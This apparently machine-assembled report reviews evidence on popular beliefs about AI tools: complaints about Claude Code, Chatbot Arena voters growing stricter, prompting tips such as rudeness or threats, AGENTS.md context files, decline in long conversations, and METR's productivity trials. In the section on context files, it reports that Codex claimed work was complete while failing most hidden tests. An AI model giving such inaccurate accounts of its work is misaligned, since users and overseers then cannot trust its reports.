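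The denial is easiest to accept for the deletion error, because a company trying to save computing power would have had no reason to want requests to use more of it. The denial is harder to judge for the effort level, which Anthropic chose to lower knowing that results would be slightly worse. It is accurate only if "models" means the weights and not the product that people use. Anthropic's stated reasons were speed and users' token consumption, but less reasoning also saves the company computing power, and the published evidence can't show how much that influenced the decision.

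The log analysis also partly tests the common suspicion that Claude reasons less when demand is high. From 8 March to 1 April, the estimated length of its reasoning was about 18% lower in the evening and at night, California time, than during working hours. Users had predicted the opposite. The analysis still concludes that Anthropic was rationing reasoning, because the figures varied more from hour to hour than before. But the highest hourly figure comes from only 13 pieces of reasoning, so chance could have produced much of that variation.

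In an earlier article, Nolan (2026) quotes a research manager at Microsoft who found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" at maximum effort, which the lower default effort setting can't explain. Even users who accepted the technical explanation resented the delay. After the postmortem, several users said on X that they felt "gaslit". One, Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai, wrote that the denials had made people question the quality of their own work.

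### Do users' standards rise?

While users argued about Claude Code, Axios mentioned another theory, that people had got used to something that once seemed magical. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this idea using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models.

A visitor to the site writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes that one answer is better, that they tie or that both are bad, and only then learns the models' names. The researchers used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, covering 2,231 pairs of models. Both models in each pair were frozen, such as dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic or models with published weights.

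The study assumes that a voter has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept. If the two answers seem to have qualities q₁ and q₂, the voter rejects both when

max(q₁, q₂) < r.

For a given pair of models, "both are bad" votes can therefore become more common because r rises, because voters look harder and notice more flaws, or because the answers are worse. The researchers call a voter "pickier" in the first two cases. They estimated the trend by comparing each pair of models with itself over time, so the arrival of better or worse models couldn't affect the result.

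The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3% about five months later.

Voters' preferences between the models barely changed over the same period. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in seven and a half months, but voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start, to within two points. If one model in a pair had got worse, the stronger model's share of those choices should usually have changed. The ranking was less steady in 2023, but there were few votes then.

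To check whether the rise came from new voters being stricter than old ones, Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed 24,508 voters who had used the site for at least a month. These voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Among voters who had judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though this rests on just 11,642 votes. Later newcomers were harsher too, with their first vote 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. They had probably used better models elsewhere first.

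Models on the site improved, but people rejected both answers about as often as before. An average model on the site in August 2024 had an expected score of about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. People voted "both are bad" 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

### How far the Arena study goes

Harder prompts are the most serious rival explanation, because the published data don't include the prompts. They do include labels for language, subject and difficulty, which another language model assigned by the same criteria throughout. Adjusting for these labels lowered the trend only slightly, to 1.63 points a month, and for easy English prompts it was still 1.30. But labels can miss gradual changes in what people ask. The best check would use identical prompts. Among prompts that recurred often, the trend was 1.61 points a month,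 but these prompts had so few votes that the true figure could be zero.

A model's answers can also change while its weights stay frozen, because the company can change how it serves the model. The researchers checked for this by tracking the length of answers from 40 models, and only eight met their standard for stability. The rise was smaller among pairs of those eight, at 1.16 points a month, but still clear. It also appeared for 17 of the 18 models with the most votes. Separate faults in so many models from different companies are much less likely than a change in the voters or their prompts.

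The study can't distinguish higher expectations from closer scrutiny. It also can't prove that better models caused the change, because the models on the site improved so steadily that their quality is almost impossible to separate from time. The voters had chosen to compare chatbots. The researchers tracked them by IP address, which several people may share.

The main limitation is that the data end in August 2024. They can't be used to judge later complaints, including those about Claude Code, and nobody knows whether standards have kept rising at the same rate. The votes also concern answers in a chat window, and a programmer who watches an agent break a working program has a much clearer sign of failure than a feeling that an answer could have been better.

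### What a surge of complaints shows

A surge of complaints is a good reason to test a product, but by itself it can't show what has changed or by how much. Reporting bias alone can make complaints rise when nothing has changed.

How quickly complaints surge can help identify their cause. At the rate seen on Chatbot Arena, users' rising standards would add about 2.6 percentage points to outright rejections in six weeks. That seems too slow to cause a sudden surge by itself, although a widely shared post could prompt many people to voice disappointment that had been building for months. If complaints start on a particular day, in one product, a recent change to that product is a more likely cause.

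Specific complaints are also more useful than general ones. Reports that Claude Code was forgetful, repeated itself and used up allowances too quickly closely matched the effects of the deletion error, while "Claude got dumber" would have fitted all five explanations. Anthropic credited its diagnosis to users who had sent in their sessions or posted reproducible examples.

A company's denial needs to be read just as carefully. In April 2026, Anthropic correctly said that its API was unaffected, but Claude Code had got worse, as users claimed. Someone who asked only whether the model had changed would have wrongly concluded that Claude Code had not got worse.

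Nobody yet knows how often such complaints are justified. Companies publish postmortems when they find a fault, but they seldom announce that they investigated complaints and found nothing. The confirmed cases are therefore a selected sample, and so are the viral claims that turned out to be unfounded. The faults of 2025 and 2026 show that users can notice a real decline before the company can reproduce it, so dismissing their complaints as imagined is a poor first response.

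## Do the prompting and setup tips that communities share work?

Few of the popular tips that researchers have tested reliably improve results. Insulting a model helped in one experiment and did harm in others, and files of standing instructions for coding agents have also had mixed results.

### Why useless tips survive

Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of tasks of some kind, and someone tries a worthless tip on ten of them. The chance of eight or more successes is

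45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² + 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.38.

If 1,000 people try the tip, about 383 will see the model do better than its usual rate, and about 28 of them will see ten successes out of ten. About 150 others will see five successes or fewer, but they will probably drop the tip without posting about it.

Most people who try a tip don't run the same tasks without it, and many try it only after something has gone wrong. If a model usually succeeds at a task 70% of the time and the first failure was just bad luck, sending the same prompt again would work 70% of the time. Adding a phrase that has no effect would therefore seem to fix the problem just as often.

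A small comparison run doesn't help much. If each of the 1,000 people also tried ten tasks without the tip, about 403 would still score higher with it, and about 110 would score at least three successes higher. Someone would need about 290 tasks with the tip and another 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement in success rate from 70% to 80% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

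Companies also replace models faster than people can test tips on them. Someone who starts using a new phrase in the week that a better model comes out may credit the phrase with the improvement. A tip can also stop helping, and few people will notice, because leaving an extra sentence in a prompt takes almost no effort. Published tests go out of date too. Several of the experiments on tone used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so their results may not apply to its successors.

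### Do rude prompts work better than polite ones?

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones, ten times each. The very polite prompts began with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones with phrases such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered 80.8% of the questions correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude.

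Four percentage points on a 50-question test is two questions. The difference easily passed the researchers' significance tests, but these compared repeated runs on the same questions. They show that GPT-4o did consistently better on these 50 questions when insulted, not that it would do better on others. If tone makes no difference in general, and two questions happen to be sensitive to the wording, there is a one in four chance that GPT-4o will do better on both with the rude version.

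Dobariya and Kumar (February 2026) repeated the test for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, and the gap almost disappeared. They also tried 570 questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects, and added flattering and threatening prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Tone | GPT-4o, 50 questions, 2025 | GPT-4o, 50 questions, 2026 | GPT-4o, 570 questions | GPT-5-nano, 570 questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 570 questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 570 questions |
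|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | – | – | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | – | – | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

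No tone was best for every model. Threats produced Gemini 2.5 Flash's best score and GPT-5-nano's worst, which was 11 points below its score with a neutral tone. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by about 10 points but made almost no difference to GPT-4o's.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, on a larger set of 1,446 questions from six subjects. The models did worse with very rude prompts than with neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, but mostly by less than two points. The largest loss was 3.2 points, for Llama on philosophy. Only four of the study's 54 comparisons between tones within a subject were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three significant results.

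An earlier study by Yin and colleagues (2024) is the usual source for the claim that rudeness makes answers worse. According to Dobariya and Kumar, it found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse with the rudest prompts, which called the model a "scumbag". But GPT-4 got 76.5% right with the rudest prompt and 75.8% with the politest.

The studies' results differ partly because the effects are small and depend on the model. In a test of only 50 questions, the answers to a couple of them can determine which tone scores higher. "Rude" also means different things in different studies, from mild condescension to abuse, so researchers may be measuring the effects of particular words rather than rudeness in general.

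The rest of the prompt matters too. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, asked the same four models to reason step by step and used new opening phrases of similar length for each tone. Each model's accuracy varied by less than three points across the seven tones. GPT-5-nano scored 86.9% when threatened and 86.4% when addressed neutrally, so its earlier 11-point loss had disappeared. Either the reasoning or the new wording could explain the change.

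Tone had a larger effect on answer length. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote an average of 1,222 tokens (fragments of text) in reply to neutral prompts and 2,195 in reply to polite ones. GPT-4o's answers were shortest when the prompt was rude, but the rude prompts included an instruction not to "give any extra text", which may have shortened the answers instead of the rudeness.

### Do tips and threats work?

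Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said on a podcast in May 2025 that "models tend to do better if you threaten them", according to Search Engine Journal. Some users instead promise the model a tip for a good answer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas at Wharton's Generative AI Labs in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. They compared nine prompts with a plain one on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ran almost 5,000 trials per prompt on each model, according to Aktagon's *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance?* (2026).

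Offering a model a tip or threatening it had no meaningful effect on overall performance on difficult benchmarks. Results on individual questions sometimes changed a lot, and Search Engine Journal reports improvements of up to 36%. But Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which prompts would help with which questions.

Chance can produce swings of that size. Suppose a model gets each of 200 questions right half the time, and each question is asked 25 times with a threat and 25 times without. Even if the threat does nothing, the success rate will be at least 36 points higher with the threat on one or two of the questions. A user who tries the threat on one of those questions will have what looks like strong evidence that it works.

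Some of the swings may still be real. A company that sends a model the same kind of request thousands of times a day could test several wordings and keep the best one. Someone who asks a different question each time can't do this, so only the average effect matters to them.

### Do context files help coding agents?

More than 60,000 public software projects include context files such as AGENTS.md, which the makers of coding agents recommend. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The researchers ran four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on two sets of tasks. The first had 300 tasks from popular Python projects without context files, so the agents generated their own. The second had 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied a context file.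 An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests for the task.

Files generated by the agents lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Chance could explain all three changes, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Context files also increased the cost of running the agents by over 20% on average.

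The agents did follow the instructions. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests, and searched and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Many context files include an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help the agents find the relevant code in fewer steps.

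This may explain why so many programmers believe in context files. Someone who writes "use uv" and then sees the agent use it has good evidence that the file affects what the agent does. They may also conclude, without separate evidence, that the file makes the code more likely to work. Sometimes the programmer only wants the agent to follow the instructions, for instance if everyone on a team has to use the same tools. The success rates in this study don't measure that benefit.

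Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result in July with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Claude Code's success rate | Codex's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

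These differences are small, but the experiment was too small to detect even large ones reliably. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point change, and that detecting a 10-point change reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri also examined attempts that had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent wrote a new optimisation step but introduced a bug. In another, it renewed an expired login only after a request had failed, although the task required renewing it in advance. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in these cases rather than knowledge of the project, so a context file couldn't have supplied what was missing.

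One practical tip may have helped. The context file for a project called opshin included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With that file in every prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, and it involves five tasks at most, so the result is tentative and worth testing further.

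### Why some studies find benefits

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) cites two studies that found benefits from context files. In one, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Codex made 124 small changes to ten projects, with and without the projects' context files. With the files, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text Codex wrote fell by 17%.

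This doesn't contradict the finding that context files leave success rates unchanged, because Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 of the results, but only to confirm that Codex had made a real attempt. The conflict over cost is also smaller than it looks, because median use was about 1% higher with a context file once the text that Codex read is included. The code changes were small, at most 100 lines each, and the researchers had selected projects whose files described their structure and conventions. A good file may save an agent some exploration on a quick fix but still lead it to do extra work on a larger task.

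The other study, *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that context files increased success. The researchers tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks that it had solved once or twice in three earlier attempts. It solved 50.0% of them without any rules and between 56.9% and 63.8% with rules, depending on which of seven sets it was given. Rules drawn at random from public projects did as well as carefully chosen ones, at 63.8%, and rules written for a different kind of programming did slightly better than relevant rules. The researchers suggest that having any instructions at all makes the agent work more carefully.

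A simpler explanation would be that the run without rules was unlucky. All seven sets of rules were compared with that same run, so a low score there would make all seven look good. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, Claude Code solved 60.3% without rules. At least three of the seven sets had scored lower than that.

Zhang and colleagues also removed 18 rules one at a time and looked for changes of more than five points. The three rules that seemed to help were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", while the four that seemed to hurt were all positive instructions, such as "follow code style". This could be useful to anyone writing a context file, but the test used only 35 tasks, so a change of two tasks was enough to count. The pattern disappears if the threshold is ten points.

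The same study has a little evidence on another popular tip, telling a model to act as an expert. Rules about persona and general approach scored somewhere between rules about software architecture (53.4%) and rules about tools and procedures (63.8%), and chance could explain the whole range. The persona category also includes advice such as "think step by step", so the study doesn't cleanly test whether telling a model to act as an expert improves its work.

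A context file can also do harm. Dhuri gave four agents small programming tasks with and without a 278-word file of rules. One rule required idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex added them to tasks that didn't specify them, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the tasks as written, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the file's length didn't cause the drop.

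Codex's own tests passed, but in 11 of its 36 steps it reported that the work was complete when it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri wrote both the rules and the tests, and decided that the task should take priority over the rules when they conflicted. Another programmer might have preferred what Codex did. Still, the result shows that a sentence that is harmless to three agents can harm the work of a fourth. Even the company that makes an agent can misjudge an instruction, as Anthropic did when it told Claude Code to keep its answers short.

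Context files can also become outdated. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated file in about 90% of their choices. After the researchers added one sentence to address the problem, the share of choices that matched the project's actual code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

These findings favour short files of specific facts that an agent can't easily discover, such as which command to run or which test is slow. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) cites related research in which rules that named concrete commands or file paths accounted for most of the gains from "skills" (packages of instructions that agents load when needed). Format seems to matter less. McMillan, cited in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), found limited differences between formats, lengths and positions, but found that agents followed their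 instructions less well as an interaction went on.

### Do long conversations make answers worse?

Users say that a model's answers get worse as a conversation gets longer. They call this "context rot", and tests support the belief better than they support most popular tips. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that measured several of the underlying problems. These studies found that irrelevant material distracts models, that models have difficulty tracking changing facts, and that they overlook information in the middle of long inputs.

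Şenol's first experiment, published in November 2026, used 48 maths problems and revealed each one over four to nine messages. The models received either the whole conversation so far or only the user's messages from it. Including the models' earlier replies lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate from 89.6% to 68.8%, and that of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 35.4% to 6.3%. Llama 4 Scout's rate fell from 95.8% to 85.4%, which could be due to chance.

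Mistral often kept requesting more information after it had everything it needed, but answered when its earlier requests were hidden. This matches earlier work on maths problems but may not extend to programming, where Li and colleagues found that models did worse without their earlier replies.

The second experiment used conversations of 100 messages. In each message, the user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current situation. Long conversations often get harder as they go on, which could make a model seem to get worse, so Şenol controlled the difficulty of the questions. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations. All three got about 60% of answers right in the first five messages and about 10% after the twentieth.

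Şenol then replaced the history with a short, correct summary of the current situation. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, the models answered 82% to 86% of questions correctly after the twentieth message, compared with 10% to 14% when they had the full history. The summary shortened the input, removed the model's earlier replies and corrected any mistakes in them, so the experiment can't show how much length alone contributed to the difference.

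All three models were small or fairly old. Şenol had to leave out a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. This experiment alone is not enough reason to expect today's strongest models to collapse after 20 messages, although Li and colleagues found that newer models still do worse when users give them instructions piecemeal.

A user might not notice the decline, because a model that has settled on a wrong figure can still reason consistently from it. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five messages to 8% in the last twenty, but its reasoning remained almost as coherent. Şenol also sampled several replies to the same message, and their wording became slightly more alike over the conversation.

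Even a user who can check every answer may struggle to detect a moderate decline in a single conversation. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy, δ, that someone could detect 80% of the time while raising a false alarm 5% of the time:

δ ≈ (1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁) / √n.

Here n is the number of answers checked, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations for a single answer before and after the drop, each equal to √(p(1 − p)) when the model is right with probability p. For a model that starts at 80% accuracy, 20 answers are enough to detect a drop of about 24 points, and 20 answers from each of six conversations are enough to detect a drop of about 10 points. One person's impression that a chat has started to go bad is therefore weak evidence unless the decline is severe, even though the general belief that this happens is sound.

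Şenol recommends keeping the current state of a task outside the conversation and sending it with each request. A programmer could do this with a short file that lists what is finished, what has changed and what remains. In the experiment, a separate program calculated the summaries, so they were always right. A summary written by the model can carry the model's mistakes into the new chat, so the user needs to check it first.

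## Can practitioners tell how much AI helps them?

The time an AI tool saves depends partly on its reliability, because someone has to check its work and fix its mistakes. People who overrate the tool will check too little, so they will seem to save more time than they do. Someone who notices that work is going faster may also wrongly conclude that the tool rarely makes mistakes.

### How checking limits the time saved

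Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes this relationship with a simple model. An AI tool's draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Repairing it takes R minutes, and an error that nobody catches costs c minutes later. It makes sense to keep checking as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute on average, so the best checking time is

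V = κ ln(q(c − R)/κ),

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose it takes an average of 5 minutes to find an error and 10 minutes to repair it, and an uncaught error wastes 10 hours. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the user should check each one for about 12 minutes. A user who thinks only 1% are wrong will check for less than a minute. This second user will finish each draft 12.3 minutes sooner, but 8.5% of the drafts will still contain errors, compared with 0.85% for the first user. The extra errors will waste an average of 45.8 minutes per draft, so the second user appears faster but loses 33.5 minutes per draft overall. Too much distrust wastes less time in this example, since a user who expects an error in every draft loses only about 7 minutes on each.

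An experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited by Lijo, fits this pattern. It included a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took an average of 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much or thought that a task in an experiment wasn't worth much checking.

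Reviewing everything a model produces limits how much time it can save, even if its work is perfect. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all would work at most 404/(109 + 4.5), or about 3.6, times as fast. OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure includes only the model's time.

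### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared programmers' beliefs about how much time AI saved them with measured times (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. From February to June 2025, the developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

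The developers completed 246 tasks. They had forecast that AI would reduce their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions than the developers did, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers were wrong mainly about how AI would affect their speed. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI, so they had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longest.

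The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. Lijo reanalysed the data with a method designed for small groups and got an interval from −0.2% to 42%, which just includes no effect. Both intervals are far from a 20% time saving, so the trial is better evidence that developers overestimated AI's help than that AI slowed them down.

The average also doesn't show how often AI helped. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the results are consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

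### Why might AI have slowed developers down?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks.

| Evidence | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Likely to have contributed | Too much optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the projects |
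| Unclear | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; AI leading developers to do more than the task required; the order of the tasks; which developers took part; trading speed for less effort; lower-quality first versions; below-average use of AI tools; waiting for AI; failure to get the best from the models |
| Unlikely to have contributed | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; dropped tasks; the measure of time; the statistical method; outdated models |

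They describe this analysis as speculative, because the sample was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

The developers lost time to unreliable AI output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting and doing nothing visible on screen.

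The developers' optimism about AI may have increased the time they lost, because the rules allowed them to use AI but didn't require it. A developer who recognised the tasks on which AI would waste time could have done those by hand, but developers who expected AI to save time had little reason to.

Inexperience with AI doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Much longer practice might still have helped.

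### Why the follow-up probably underestimates AI's help

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that it gave an unreliable result, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR (2026) still published estimates from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

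| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new to the second | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. Both are also likely to be underestimates of how much AI helps, because the people and tasks it helps most were the most likely to be missing. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

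Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the experiment, it will find no saving.

Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from working without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long each task took. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

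Developers who refuse to work without AI show what they expect from it, and the first trial found that such expectations can be badly wrong. Some people may also find work with AI more pleasant, even when it isn't faster. After talking with participants, METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

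### Newer ways to measure AI's help

In November 2026, METR tried a study design that avoids both kinds of refusal. All participants get an AI model, and they all get the same task, so they can't withhold the ones that suit AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. They were 1.8 times as fast, but this measures the gain from using a better model rather than from using AI at all.

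Researchers can also look at how much people produce. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa argued that coding agents alone had therefore more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

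The quality of AI-assisted code matters because reviewing it may take up some of the time saved in writing it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of software work at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A programmer may therefore be right that AI speeds up their coding but still overestimate how much time it saves the team.

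METR's broader estimates for AI companies measure how fast a company makes progress, which can increase without each researcher saving a similar share of their time. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

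### What technical workers report

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers how much AI helped them. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question's wording, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

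The time AI saves can differ from the value it adds because people take on tasks they would never have done by hand. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up anything else. The week's work would then have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without AI. If the website isn't very useful, the value of their work has risen much less.

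Participants remembered AI making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, estimated 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These answers aren't very precise. The answers to two of the questions about value should have roughly matched, but they differed enough to surprise the researchers. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

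METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group the researchers examined. METR suggests four possible reasons:

- they know that people have overestimated AI's help before, so their estimates are closer to the truth
- they give those earlier findings too much weight
- their work includes different kinds of tasks
- they are less able to switch to tasks on which AI adds a lot of value.

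METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which committed users are surer of a technology than the people who study it. But the first two explanations both predict low answers, so the survey can't distinguish between them unless someone also measures how much AI actually helps the staff.

The researchers also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more measures of value. They could check public work by two of them and were confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that didn't match what the researchers knew of AI agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but the researchers thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. They had too little information to judge the other two. These seven gave the most extreme answers, so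 their cases are weak evidence about whether the typical answer of 1.4 to 2 times is too high.

InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers in Atlassian's survey who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. METR's participants reported the opposite trend, although they were recalling the earlier year. Tools have improved since 2025, so a likely reason for Atlassian's result is a change in how developers estimate savings or in which developers answered. More time spent checking AI output could also contribute.

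Researchers tend to find AI more helpful when they ask people about its effects than when they measure results. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026) found that positive effects were more common in perceived than in objective findings. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, reports a gap of roughly 70 percentage points between the highest self-reported gains and the lowest measured effects. But those extremes come from different people doing different work, so the figure doesn't measure how much a typical user exaggerates.

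### How the 19% figure became a folk belief

Becker and colleagues warned readers not to generalise from their first trial. They thought AI could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up even developers like those in the trial. But "AI makes developers 19% slower" is much easier to repeat than the full finding, which covered 16 experienced developers using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well. People who share the number without those details turn a controlled result into a folk belief about AI in general.

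People were still repeating the 19% slowdown figure in 2026. In March, the blog post *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2026) contrasted it with the finding that 92% of developers used AI tools in 2026, as if both figures described the same tools. In July, the Chinese news portal Sina carried an article titled *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), or "AI code-writing lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". The headline's number is old and also slightly wrong. If tasks take 19% longer, developers do about 84% as much work per hour (1/1.19), a fall of 16%.

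Researchers can also leave out a trial's date. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) correctly describes the developers as experienced maintainers working on their own projects, but its summary of the trial doesn't say which tools they used. A reader in May 2026 could easily have assumed that the result applied to the agents then in use.

After METR's February follow-up, some people made the opposite mistake and claimed that METR had found an 18% boost in productivity. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post from April, corrects this claim. The figure came from the ten returning developers, its interval included zero, and METR had said the data were unreliable. Some readers also learned of the follow-up late. In Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, the writer remembered the first study being "all over the place" but came across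 the follow-up only some time after its publication.

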